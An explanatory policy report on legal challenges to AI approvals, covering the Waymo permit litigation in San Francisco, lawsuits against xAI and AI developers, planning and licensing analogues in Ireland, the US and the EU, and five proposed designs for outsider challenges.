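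In the hiring experiment, applicants valued the bias audit, which checks the whole system, less than half as much as an appeal in their own case. A lawsuit against an approval also concerns the whole system, so people may care less about it than about a personal appeal. However, people can bring a lawsuit themselves, which they cannot do with an audit.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe the same robotaxi permit to four groups. One would read that outsiders had no right to sue, one that they could have sued but did not, one that a residents' group sued and lost, and one that the group won and the regulator reissued the permit with stricter conditions. Participants would then rate how willing they were to accept the permit. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on a seven-point scale, detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 1,100 people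 in each group, or 4,500 in all, not many more than in the larger Swedish school experiment.

The researchers would need to include people who want the taxis as well as people who oppose them. A blind passenger who had looked forward to travelling alone loses that chance when a court suspends the service, and her acceptance of the decision counts too. If lawsuits raise acceptance among opponents but lower it by about the same amount among beneficiaries, giving outsiders standing would leave overall acceptance roughly unchanged.

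## Challenges brought against AI deployments so far

San Francisco's case against Waymo's permit is probably the closest any court has come to testing an outsider's challenge to an AI approval. The city got into court fairly easily, because California law lets an aggrieved party to a California Public Utilities Commission proceeding petition for review, and the judges ruled on the substance. The city lost largely because of choices that it and the commission had made in 2020, before driverless taxis carried the public in San Francisco.

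### The vote and the requests for a stay

On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that both companies could already offer free driverless rides there at any hour. This limited what the city could win, because cancelling the new permits would have removed the income, and much of the reason to expand, but would not by itself have taken any cars off the road.

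Police and fire officials had told the commission that week that the cars were "not ready for prime time", according to Mission Local. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma, who cast the dissenting vote, wanted the companies to explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes, and asked her colleagues to wait until 1 November. One of the three commissioners who voted in favour had been a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021 and did not recuse himself. This does not prove that his past job affected his vote, but such links make people worry about regulatory capture. According to the Los Angeles Times (2023), the commission acknowledged the safety concerns, promised to "engage with stakeholders" and noted that cities may issue traffic tickets.

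San Francisco then asked the commission to suspend both approvals. In deciding whether to grant a stay, the commission considers whether the applicant would suffer serious or irreparable harm without one, whether the applicant is likely to win, how a stay would affect others, and any other relevant factors. In its application for a rehearing, San Francisco cited almost 600 reported incidents. Waymo kept operating throughout the dispute.

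### The ruling of January 2025

San Francisco petitioned the California Court of Appeal in December 2023, after the state had taken Cruise's driverless cars off the road for other reasons. At the hearing on 19 November 2024, the city argued that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). The judges upheld Waymo's permit on 14 January 2025, 17 months after the vote to approve it.

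The court applied a very deferential test, under which San Francisco could have lost even with the better argument. California's constitution created the commission and gave it legislative and judicial powers, so its findings carry a strong presumption of correctness. Perkins Coie quotes the court as saying it would reverse the commission only if "no reasonable person could reach the conclusions it did".

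The city's main complaint was that the commission had considered only the safety of passengers and ignored everyone else on the street. The court accepted that focus because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already approved the cars as safe to drive on public roads and knew far more than the commission about how they behaved. The commission could therefore reasonably rely on the DMV and concentrate on riders. This division of labour makes sense, but it made a harm such as a blocked fire engine hard to challenge in this case, because a blocked fire engine does not endanger passengers and the DMV's decision was not before the court. Someone contesting an AI approval may likewise need to work out which of several agencies is legally responsible for the harm, and challenge that agency's decision.

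San Francisco also argued that such a controversial permit needed a fuller procedure than an advice letter, the streamlined written request Waymo had used. The court replied that the commission may choose its own procedures and that the 2020 decision had authorised this one.

The judges found that Waymo's incidents were few and relatively minor, which was enough to support the commission's finding of a "good safety record". Isolated traffic violations did not matter either, because the commission denies or revokes permits only for repeated or egregious ones. San Francisco had offered a figure suggesting that driverless cars crashed more often than human drivers. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reports that the court rejected it as an "extrapolated number" from limited data that did not account for differences such as rural driving.

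Such figures can easily mislead. Suppose a fleet has four crashes in its first million miles, and human drivers average two per million. The fleet's crash rate is twice the human average, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have four or more crashes in that distance about one time in seven. The human average also includes quiet rural roads, so the right comparison for a city fleet might be higher than two. Only more miles or the company's detailed records can settle the question, and California had not made those records easy to get. When somebody requested Waymo's crash data in 2021, the DMV invited the company to seek a court order blocking full release, according to the Los Angeles Times.

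Later evidence partly supports the judges. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) describes Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. San Francisco's concern about emergency services has held up better. Comments from SFMTA (2026), the city's transport agency, record that after power cuts began on 20 December 2025, the commission itself asked how stalled driverless cars had affected police and firefighters.

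### Too early in 2020, too late in 2023

The commission had settled the policy behind Waymo's permit in a November 2020 decision that set up a programme for driverless taxis to charge fares. The court held that the commission did not have to reopen that decision when Waymo applied, and noted that no party had challenged it.

San Francisco had contested it, though only before the commission and only on environmental grounds. SFMTA's *Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2020), filed jointly with the county's transport authority, argued that the California Environmental Quality Act required a study first, because more cars would mean more congestion and emissions. It mentioned emergency access only as one of the environmental effects to study. The agencies asked the commission, if it would not order a study, at least to describe the programme as a temporary phase for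 gathering information.

In its *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing* (2021), the California Public Utilities Commission refused to conduct an environmental review, reasoning that adopting rules does not itself put any cars on the road and that the effects of later permits were "far too speculative" to assess. It did accept the fallback request, making the programme Phase I and promising to begin Phase II within three years of the first deployment permit, using the data collected in the meantime. Anyone could raise environmental review again at that point. The commission also declined to set goals for congestion, kerb use or city operations in Phase I, saying that those questions required detailed knowledge of a particular city.

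The concession San Francisco won also postponed its complaint. When the city returned in 2023, after about a year of dealing with stalled cars, the commission's staff told it that the policy was settled. The city could not then challenge the 2020 decision on street safety grounds, because California law bars parties from raising in court any ground they left out of their application for rehearing, and they have only 30 days to apply. The city would have had to make a detailed safety case in December 2020, when it had almost no incidents to cite.

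Any AI regulator that first writes general rules and then approves individual systems under them could create the same problem. Outsiders would not have evidence until after the rules were written, and by then the regulator would consider only whether the system meets the rules.

California courts may now defer less to the Public Utilities Commission. In Supreme Court of California's *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2025), environmental and consumer groups contested a cut in what utilities pay customers for the power they generate. The court ruled in August 2025 that the Court of Appeal should have used its own judgment when reviewing the commission's decision. Bond Case Briefs' *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2025) quotes the court's description of the earlier approach as "unduly deferential". That dispute was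 about what a statute meant, so the change probably matters most for San Francisco's argument that the commission had a legal duty to protect the whole public. It would help the city much less in disputing whether Waymo's record was good, and it would not revive objections the city failed to raise in 2020.

### Objections to Waymo's later expansions

A company with a permit needs approval only from the commission's staff to change its service in a way that affects its passenger safety plan. Outsiders can object and ask the commissioners to review the staff's decision. The table shows what happened to three of Waymo's requests.

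| Request | Who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fares throughout San Francisco, decided 2023 | San Francisco, later in court | Commission approved; court upheld the permit |
| Expansion of the service, decided 2024 | San Mateo County, Los Angeles's transport department, San Francisco's transport authority, a taxi workers' alliance | Commission upheld the staff's approval and denied Los Angeles a rehearing |
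| More of the Bay Area, including San José, decided 2025 | Nobody; 23 responses in support | Staff approved after 54 days |

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024) identifies the objectors to the 2024 expansion, and its *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* records its refusal to rehear Los Angeles's challenge. The 2025 figures come from the staff's letter to Waymo (California Public Utilities Commission, 2025). In August 2026 the staff approved a further update to Waymo's safety plan (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

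Opponents of solar farms on federal land also brought most of their challenges early and then stopped. Local governments may have stayed silent in 2025 because they had grown used to the cars, or because they had learned that objecting did not work. The second explanation is at least plausible, because the Court of Appeal had ruled against San Francisco only ten weeks before Waymo applied. The city has since moved some of its effort to a rulemaking on driverless taxis that the commission opened in August 2025. There it can argue about policy directly, which the staff did not let it do in 2023.

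### Two restrictions by the regulator

The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road about three weeks after a serious accident, while San Francisco was still waiting for the commission and the courts. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

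The second restriction was narrower, since Waymo's cars could still use city streets. On 11 November 2026, according to Fortune, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) quotes the company referring to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101.

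The DMV did not have to prove standing or overcome a presumption that another body's decision was right. It could also restrict only the part of the service that had gone wrong, whereas a court reviewing a permit usually has to uphold the decision, cancel it or send it back. Even if San Francisco had won, it would have had to wait 17 months for the result.

But the DMV acted after the cars had already misbehaved, and in Cruise's case after someone was badly injured. San Francisco had sought conditions beforehand, objecting in May 2023 that the draft approval would let Waymo run a fleet of unlimited size on freeways as well as city streets. Quick suspension also depends on the regulator wanting to act, so it is least reliable where an outside challenge would matter most. It works best when failures are visible and the operator can switch the system off. If a hiring system quietly rejects good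 applicants, there may be no accident to prompt an order.

### Lawsuits over buildings, noise and power

Several other disputes concern the physical sites AI companies need. A plaintiff can win these cases without any judge considering whether the AI system itself should be in use.

Santa Monica sued Waymo over two lots on Broadway where it charges and services its taxis. Neighbours had complained of noise, lights and traffic through the night. In the summer of 2026 a trial judge found that the city would probably prove a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or comfort. He barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. Less than three weeks later, the Court of Appeal suspended his order before it had received the city's written opposition (Santa Monica Lookout, *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now*, 2026).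 By mid-September the court had overturned the order, but the nuisance claim will still go to trial (Hall, *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*, 2026).

The trial judge weighed residents' lost sleep against Waymo's lost hours, much as a judge deciding on a stay would. He could make that comparison because the harm was ordinary and local, and it would be much harder for a judge asked to suspend a frontier model.

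The largest of these cases is the NAACP's suit against Elon Musk's AI company xAI. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation sued in federal court in Mississippi over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, which power a data centre across the state line in Memphis that runs the chatbot Grok. The NAACP alleges that xAI never obtained the air permit that the Clean Air Act requires. The Act allows citizen suits, so the plaintiffs did not have to wait for a regulator. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's law firms, says the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and is half a mile from homes.

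In its complaint the NAACP asks the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, order pollution controls and impose penalties. On 6 May it also asked for an immediate halt, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* puts the maximum penalty at $124,400 per day of violation. The complaint dates the turbines' installation and operation from 1 August 2025, so a single violation lasting from then until the end of October 2026 could cost up to about $57 million, although judges may impose far less.

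xAI replied that the NAACP had no standing. The US Department of Justice and Mississippi's governor backed its attempt to have the case dismissed, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Earthjustice reports that the judge rejected the department's effort on 20 October and xAI's motion on 30 October, six and a half months after the suit began. The case can now proceed, but the judge has yet to decide whether xAI broke the law.

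People near the plant breathe its exhaust, which is the sort of injury that federal courts recognise most readily. Somebody harmed by one of Grok's answers would gain nothing from the suit, and if the NAACP wins, xAI could keep offering Grok by getting a permit or buying its electricity elsewhere. Outsiders may also have to fight the government as well as the developer. In this case, federal lawyers supported xAI even though, by Earthjustice's account, the federal Environmental Protection Agency had ruled that such turbines need permits before they run.

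Residents in Georgia have sued over the zoning of a site for an OpenAI data centre. Neighbours who contest a zoning decision there generally have to show a special loss that other property owners do not share. People who live beside the site can often show such a loss, but someone who only objects to what OpenAI will compute there cannot.

### The suit to halt new models

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI, and Public Citizen, the consumer group that lost the tyre-pressure case. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summarises the central allegation as being that the companies knowingly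 created technology that poses catastrophic risks.

Because no public body had approved the models, the groups had no decision to challenge. They sued under California's unfair competition law, which lets plaintiffs treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the alleged wrongs are endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, which is close to how California defines a nuisance. The theory is therefore similar to Santa Monica's, except that it concerns harm to the whole public rather than a neighbourhood, and the worst of that harm has not happened yet.

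The groups base their standing on the money and staff time they say they have already had to divert from other work to deal with the dangers these models create. They therefore do not have to estimate how likely their members are to die, which was the problem that defeated Public Citizen before. California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's highest court accepted diverted staff time as such a loss. A federal court would probably turn the groups away, because the US Supreme Court held in the mifepristone case that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". That difference alone may explain why they chose a state court.

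Swenson reports that the groups' complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful acts by AI systems, as well as the defendant companies' own warnings. She also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. Such statements make it hard for a company to call the danger imaginary. But an executive's guess about the whole field does not show that a particular model would cause the harm, and a judge would need evidence closer to that before stopping the model. The incidents come closer, although they are far smaller than the catastrophe the groups fear.

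The remedy sought is probably the weakest part of the case. California judges can decline to apply the unfair competition law when an order would make them act as regulators, as supervising which models five companies may train would. They could reasonably leave that to Congress. The plaintiffs might still succeed in part, for example by winning a narrower order on security testing or forcing the companies to hand over documents. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) describes the same claims and demand for a halt. The case was only three weeks old in early December.

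A state government can go further with similar claims because, unlike a campaign group, it does not need to have suffered an injury itself. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, Florida's other requests include limits on collecting children's data and an order to stop presenting ChatGPT as safe. These demands would change a product already on sale, and a judge could enforce most of them without deciding whether the product should exist.

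A plaintiff who sues a developer directly can demand internal documents and question witnesses, while a court reviewing a regulator's approval normally looks only at the regulator's file. The judge in a direct suit also does not have to defer to an agency. But the plaintiff has to prove that the company acted unlawfully, whereas someone challenging an approval can win by showing that the regulator left something out.

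### How far these cases can be generalised

San Francisco's lawsuit is the only one of these that challenged an approval and reached a ruling on it. Its defeat is weak evidence about the odds for other challengers, because a single loss would be likely if they won one case in five, roughly the success rate of people who sue under NEPA, but would still happen half the time if they won half their cases. A researcher would need about 36 decided cases to distinguish a 40 percent success rate from a 20 percent one with reasonable confidence. The San Francisco case is useful for the reasons the judges gave, though one of them, deference to the commission, may already be out of date.

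Outsiders have had more success challenging systems that governments use themselves. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped the state from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to flag possible benefit fraud, after civil rights groups sued. That August the Court of Appeal in England ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not properly checked the software for bias. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought the case after cameras had probably scanned his face. Both rulings rested largely on the right to privacy, which gave the people affected a claim of their own against the body using the system, but a pedestrian has no comparable right against a commission that lets a taxi company charge fares.

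The American plaintiffs also have unusually good resources. San Francisco has its own lawyers, and its transport and fire departments record what happens on the streets. Two environmental law organisations represent the NAACP. A pedestrian injured by an approved car would be more likely to sue the company for damages, and her case would probably settle without anyone asking whether the regulator should have approved the car.

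## How rules on access, deadlines and remedies change the results

San Francisco's defeat is weak evidence of how the city would have done under different rules. Ireland, California, the US federal courts and the EU have each changed who may challenge an approval, how long a challenge takes or what remedies a judge can grant, mostly for housing, infrastructure and environmental decisions. The results before and after these changes can be compared, although other things usually changed at the same time.

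### Ireland's fast track for housing

Until 2017, an Irish developer planning a large housing estate applied to the local council, and objectors could appeal the council's decision to An Bord Pleanála, the national planning board. Under the Strategic Housing Development scheme, which began that year, projects of at least 100 homes or 200 student beds went straight to the board. The board had at most 16 weeks to decide, and nobody could appeal its decision. Objectors could challenge an approval only by asking the High Court for judicial review, which is expensive.

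By the end of 2021, the board had granted 249 of 401 applications, according to official figures in the records of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2022). Opponents had brought 89 cases against 74 of those permissions, or about 30 percent of them. Bennon and Wilson found a similar share of large American energy and transport projects in court, 28 percent. But US agencies win most cases under NEPA, whereas the Irish board had lost or conceded 30 of the 35 cases that had ended in a ruling or a concession. Opponents had withdrawn another eight cases, and 46 were still running.

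*Review of Strategic Housing Developments* (Reidy and Mulryan, 2024), a government staff paper, found that 23.4 percent of developments faced judicial review, according to The Irish Times' *Reintroduction of planning permission appeals may reduce legal challenges to large developments* (2024). Projects with more public comments were more likely to end up in court, so the paper suggested that judicial review had become a "pseudo-appeals mechanism". That is plausible, but a controversial project would probably attract both comments and lawsuits under any system.

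The lawsuits took much longer than the approvals. *Planning Policies and Housing Development* (2024), a University College Dublin study, examined 218 applications in County Dublin. The board took an average of 15.6 weeks to decide them and granted 175. Courts quashed 31 of these approvals, or 17.7 percent, an average of 82 weeks after the board's decision. Reidy and Mulryan give a much shorter average of 38.3 weeks for judicial reviews, probably because their figure includes cases that opponents lost and leaves out many unfinished ones.

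Even so, the fast track may have saved time on average. If every Dublin developer who lost an approval had applied again at once and waited another 15.6 weeks, those 31 projects would have taken about 113 weeks each, and the average for all 175 would have been 33 weeks. The old two-stage process could take 48 weeks or more. The 33-week average leaves out delays to other projects from unsuccessful lawsuits, but Reidy and Mulryan also found that projects with a judicial review were 10 to 19 weeks faster on average than under the old system. However, project times varied much more, since about one developer in six lost an approval more than a year after getting it.

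Removing the appeal also did less for housing than its supporters had hoped. By September 2024, about 40 percent of the Dublin projects whose approvals had survived had not started construction. The study attributes this to finance, construction costs and market conditions.

### Why the fast approvals failed in court

Most of the rulings concerned gaps in the board's reasoning or the developer's paperwork. The Irish Examiner's *An Bord Pleanála's strategic housing development decisions* describes five. In Ballincollig, near Cork, a judge quashed approval for 123 apartments because the application lacked an environmental report that EU law required. At Connolly Station in Dublin, a 741-apartment project fell outside the legal definition of strategic housing because of a car park. In Ballyboden, the developer had shown that public transport was nearby, but not that it had enough room for the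 new residents.

Fred Logue, a solicitor who brought many of these cases, told the newspaper that the projects shared a few weak points, so a win on one often affected several projects. An AI regulator that works from a template faces the same risk. If it approves 50 hiring systems using one bias test and a court finds that the test ignores a protected group, all 50 approvals become open to challenge.

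The fast track also made mistakes harder to fix. *Large Scale Residential Developments*, a guide by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, explains that the fast track had no procedure for asking the developer for missing information. The board had to decide on the application as it stood, and objectors could then challenge the decision in court over the missing information. A regulator with 30 days to examine an AI model would be in a similar position unless it could pause the deadline.

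### The appeal returns

Ireland replaced the scheme in December 2021. Large housing applications now go to the local council first, which can ask for more information. Objectors can appeal to the national board, which normally has 16 weeks to decide. In December 2022 the government told the Oireachtas (2022) that it expected the change to lead to fewer court cases.

*Two thirds of 147000 homes applied for under governments fast track planning* (The Irish Times, March 2024) reported that permissions under the new system had attracted significantly fewer legal objections. The rule change does not explain the whole decline. The Journal reported that lawsuits over fast-track projects fell 79 percent in one year, and the consultants who counted them attributed the fall largely to a drop in the number of decisions.

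The total number of lawsuits against the board kept rising after the appeal returned, from 47 in 2017 to 95 in 2022 (Oireachtas, 2023). RTÉ's *Rate of judicial reviews on downward trend, committee hears* (2026) gives 143 for 2025, with a decline only in the second half of that year. The board's chief executive attributed the decline to better decisions, several important court victories and clarification from the High Court.

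The latest figures are more encouraging for large housing projects. Coimisiún Pleanála's *Stakeholder Engagement* (2026), a presentation by the board under its new name, reports 51 lawsuits by 3 July 2026, compared with 88 a year earlier. Only seven concerned large housing projects. The board had decided 96 percent of that year's appeals over such projects within 16 weeks. Its full-time staff had grown from 254 at the end of 2023 to 310, which probably helped it meet the deadline.

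The board now wins more often too. The first row of the table covers only the fast-track scheme, while the other rows cover every kind of development. The last column leaves out cases that opponents withdrew, although the board counts those cases as successes.

| Judicial reviews | Board won | Board lost or conceded | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track housing, 2017–2021 | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| All cases, 2024 | 26 | 68 | 28% |
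| All cases, first half of 2026 | 22 | 16 | 58% |

The 2024 row comes from An Coimisiún Pleanála, which says it conceded 53 cases because it had become cautious after earlier defeats.

The Irish record is reasonable evidence that an appeal on the merits can replace some lawsuits, but these appeals delay developers. Planning permission in Ireland does not take effect until the appeal is over, so every appeal works as an automatic stay of several months. An approval challenged by judicial review stays valid while the court considers the case.

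### Deadlines for judges

California has tried to speed up environmental lawsuits while still allowing them. Since 2013, state law has set a 270-day target for courts to finish challenges, including appeals, to certain large projects that the governor has certified. The 270 days start when the court receives the official record, and the target applies only "to the extent feasible".

Judges have come close to the target in some cases and missed it badly in others. Opponents of the Golden State Warriors' basketball arena in San Francisco sued in January 2016 and lost on appeal that November, about 11 months later. In Los Angeles, a trial judge ruled against part of a development at 8150 Sunset Boulevard in April 2017, and the appeal alone lasted until March 2018. The challenge to the Sites Reservoir, a large water storage project, went through the trial and appeal courts between December 2023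 and September 2024. The Warriors and Sites cases show that judges can resolve a complex environmental dispute in under a year if they give it priority. Other people's cases may then have to wait longer, since courts don't get more judges to meet the target.

England has gone further with a 2025 law that sends claims against nationally significant infrastructure projects directly to an oral hearing, skipping the earlier decision based on written documents. Local Government Lawyer's *Government consults on extending judicial review reforms* reports plans to extend this to other major developments. The rule came into force only in 2026, so its effect on the length of cases is still unknown, but even 270 days would be too long for many AI models.

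### More deference after Seven County

In May 2025 the US Supreme Court made NEPA cases harder for challengers to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A federal appeals court had cancelled the railway's approval because the regulator had not adequately studied the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what to study and in how much detail, and held that agencies need not analyse the effects of separate projects.

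The ruling also affects remedies. The Court said a flawed study doesn't necessarily justify cancelling the approval unless there is reason to think a better study might lead the agency to reject the project, so challengers have to show that the mistake could matter to the decision.

The results so far point in the expected direction. Lower courts cancelled few approvals in the first ten months. Agencies lost outright in three of the 32 appeals court decisions that NAEP counted in 2025, compared with about a fifth of appeals in the Breakthrough Institute's earlier study. However, some of the 2025 decisions came before the Supreme Court's ruling, and the sample is so small that three more losses would double the loss rate and three fewer would reduce it to zero.

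Congress may restrict these lawsuits further. The SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, would cut the time limit for suing from six years to 150 days and generally limit lawsuits to people who had commented on the project.

If a future AI regulator's decisions received the same deference, a court would rarely second-guess which dangers the regulator had tested for. Outsiders would have most influence before the approval, when they can still add evidence to the file. To contest the testing afterwards, they would need an appeal body with the power to examine the facts for itself.

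### Becoming a party to a nuclear licence

In US nuclear licensing, people who do not become parties to the regulator's proceeding largely lose the right to contest its result. The US Supreme Court's *NRC v. Texas* (2025) concerned a 40-year licence that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had granted in 2021 for a private store of spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Texas and Fasken, a local land and minerals business, had both commented on the draft environmental study, and Fasken had also asked to join the proceeding as a party. The commission refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal.

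The Supreme Court held, six to three, that neither could sue over the licence. The statute gives a "party aggrieved" 60 days to go to court, and only the applicant and outsiders whom the commission has admitted count as parties. To be admitted, an outsider must raise a specific objection that shows a genuine dispute about a material question of law or fact. Someone whom the commission turns away can contest the refusal, but not the licence.

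As a result, the Court never decided whether the commission had the power to license such a store, which it had done nearly four years earlier. The outcome depended on the wording of the statute. The Administrative Procedure Act uses the broader term "person" aggrieved, as Sowecke and Self (2025) point out in *Justices Rewrite Rules For Challenging Enviro Agency Actions*. They advise challengers to defend their right to intervene at the agency, because commenting alone may not preserve a right to sue.

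An AI licensing law that copied the nuclear wording would greatly limit cases like San Francisco's. After the commission's staff refused to accept its protest, the city might have been able to argue in court only about whether it should have been let into the proceeding.

The rule makes objectors present their evidence while the regulator can still act on it, and it lets the applicant know early who might sue. But it also lets the regulator control who can take it to court, which is dangerous when the regulator may have grown too close to the company. A legislature could reduce the danger by letting an excluded person contest the exclusion and the approval in one case.

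### The EU's internal review

Since 2006, environmental groups have been able to ask EU institutions to reconsider some decisions. Until 2021, they could do this only for decisions addressed to particular people or companies, such as a permit for one product. Leonelli (2021), in *Access to the EU Courts in Environmental and Public Health Cases*, explained that most environmental measures apply generally, so groups could challenge very little. The 2021 reform extended the right to all non-legislative acts with legal and external effects, and Leonelli called the outcome a happy ending.

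Groups made much more use of the new right. Dukarm (2026), in *The 'Aarhus Action for Annulment' or 'Climate Change Litigation Beyond Plaumann?'*, counted 127 requests to the European Commission by February 2026, 79 of them since the reform. Requests rose from about three a year before the reform to about 18 a year after it. The Commission has rejected all 22 requests about climate policy made under the new rules, and found only eight of them admissible.

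If each request had a one-in-five chance of success, 22 rejections in a row would happen less than once in a hundred times. But the Commission examined the merits of only eight, and eight rejections in a row would happen about one time in six. The evidence is therefore stronger on admissibility than on the merits, where the record is too short to show that the Commission never changes its mind.

The right to go to court afterwards is limited. A group does not have to show that the original act affects it individually, a requirement that usually blocks outsiders in EU courts. However, the court can annul only the Commission's reply to the request, and the group cannot add new arguments. Where the decision required complex assessments, the group must show a "manifest error", which in practice means producing evidence that makes the Commission's assessment implausible. In two climate-related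 cases in 2025, the court considered the groups' arguments in detail and rejected them all.

The rules on who qualifies are a useful model for AI approvals. An organisation must have environmental protection as its stated aim and have existed for more than two years. Other people can apply if the decision affects their rights more than it affects the general public, or if they gather 4,000 supporters from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each. In either case, they need a lawyer or a qualifying organisation to represent them. Similar rules could let a digital-rights organisation, or several thousand rejected job applicants, ask for a review without having to find one person whose harm is fully documented.

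### New York's taxi drivers

Workers who lose income to a newly licensed service have a better claim if the law requires the regulator to consider their income. In 2018, after a sharp rise in Uber-style cars, New York City passed Local Law 147, which paused new licences and required the Taxi and Limousine Commission to consider drivers' earnings. In 2024 the commission started a pilot programme that would let up to 2,500 more vehicles carry pre-booked passengers. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance and two drivers sued, arguing that the programme evaded the law.

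A trial judge dismissed the drivers' case, ruling that the harm was too speculative and that competition alone did not give them standing. On 25 November 2025 an appeals court disagreed and reinstated the case, according to Casemine's *Destructive Competition and Driver Standing*. The city council's own research had found that drivers earned less when cars increased faster than trips, and the drivers did not have to lose money before suing. The court did not decide whether the programme was lawful.

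The drivers estimated that 3.5 percent more cars would cut their net earnings by about 6 percent. Earnings fall by a larger percentage than fares because the drivers' costs stay the same. For example, a driver with $70,000 in fares and $30,000 in expenses keeps $40,000. If extra cars take 3.5 percent of the fares, the driver loses $2,450, or about 6 percent of the $40,000. The court noted that a loss of a few thousand dollars can be disastrous for a working-class family.

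If New York licensed driverless taxis under the same law, drivers could make much the same argument. They would have more trouble under a licensing law that covers only safety, because New York courts usually reject competitors' claims when the statute does not mention competition. Legislators who want displaced workers to have a say could therefore write a duty to consider earnings into the law that creates the AI approval. Even then, workers who won would normally get only a proper study of the effects.

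A translator who loses clients to a general-purpose model would have a weaker case than a taxi driver. The taxi programme added a known number of cars to one market, whereas the translator's clients could have switched to any of several models. Even under a law that mentioned workers, she would find it hard to show that approving any one model caused her loss.

A right to challenge approvals can also protect incumbents at everyone else's expense. Drivers and their association may sue to keep out a service that would be cheaper, safer or more accessible to disabled passengers. Requiring the regulator to weigh those benefits alongside drivers' earnings would at least bring them to the judge's attention.

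### Five ways to let outsiders challenge an AI approval

The table sets out five designs that draw on these examples. The time limits are illustrative, and a regulator could combine several of them.

| Design | Who qualifies | Grounds | Time limit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment before approval | Anyone | Any relevant fact or objection | Six weeks for a local service, 10 days for a frontier model | Written answers; changes if the regulator agrees |
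| Admission as a party | People likely to be affected, and organisations registered in advance | A specific dispute about fact or law | Regulator rules on admission within a week | Access to evidence, questions to the applicant, right to appeal |
| Fast specialist appeal | Commenters, parties, and people who could not have objected earlier | Errors of fact, missing evidence, breaches of law | Two weeks to file, six to decide | New conditions, narrower approval or cancellation; a stay only if the appellant justifies it |
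| Complaint after deployment | Anyone with evidence of harm or malfunction | Evidence that the approval did not take into account | 30 days for a first answer, 90 for the re-examination | Repair, new conditions or suspension |
| Public advocate | One independent office, acting by itself or on request | Any, including faults in confidential test results | From the day of the application | Objections the regulator must answer; appeal and request for a stay |

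**Comment rights** are the cheapest design for outsiders and work best where those outsiders have local knowledge. Their weakness is that the regulator can answer every comment without changing anything. Rivals can also abuse the process by sending long technical objections on the last day. Publishing an application reveals the developer's plans, and a company preparing a frontier model may reasonably object to competitors learning the model's release date and abilities. A regulator could publish a summary of the planned use and safety tests and withhold the rest.

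Party status lets people test the developer's evidence instead of merely commenting on it, so it is most suitable for long-lived, high-risk uses such as robotaxi services or policing software. A competitor may join to read the test results, so the regulator should show confidential material only to a party's outside experts, who promise not to share it. The regulator can also abuse the process by demanding objections so precise that nobody could write one without the confidential file. It would be fairer to let people state a plausible concern first and refine it after seeing the evidence.

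Unlike a court, a specialist appeal panel with its own engineers and doctors could decide whether the regulator got the facts wrong. If an appeal doesn't automatically suspend the approval, the developer has little reason to pay someone to drop a weak one. The Government of Ireland's *Strengthening the Judicial Review Process* announces a ban on payments for not opposing a development. The same rule would make sense for AI, with an exception for published settlements that improve the system.

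A complaint can rely on what happened after the system went into use, so outsiders don't need to have predicted the problem. The European experience suggests that a different office from the one that approved the system should re-examine it. The law would also need to let complainants appeal a refusal. Complainants can cheat, for example by provoking a chatbot into a shocking answer after hundreds of attempts and presenting it as typical. The regulator should ask for the full record of the conversation and repeat the test before restricting anything.

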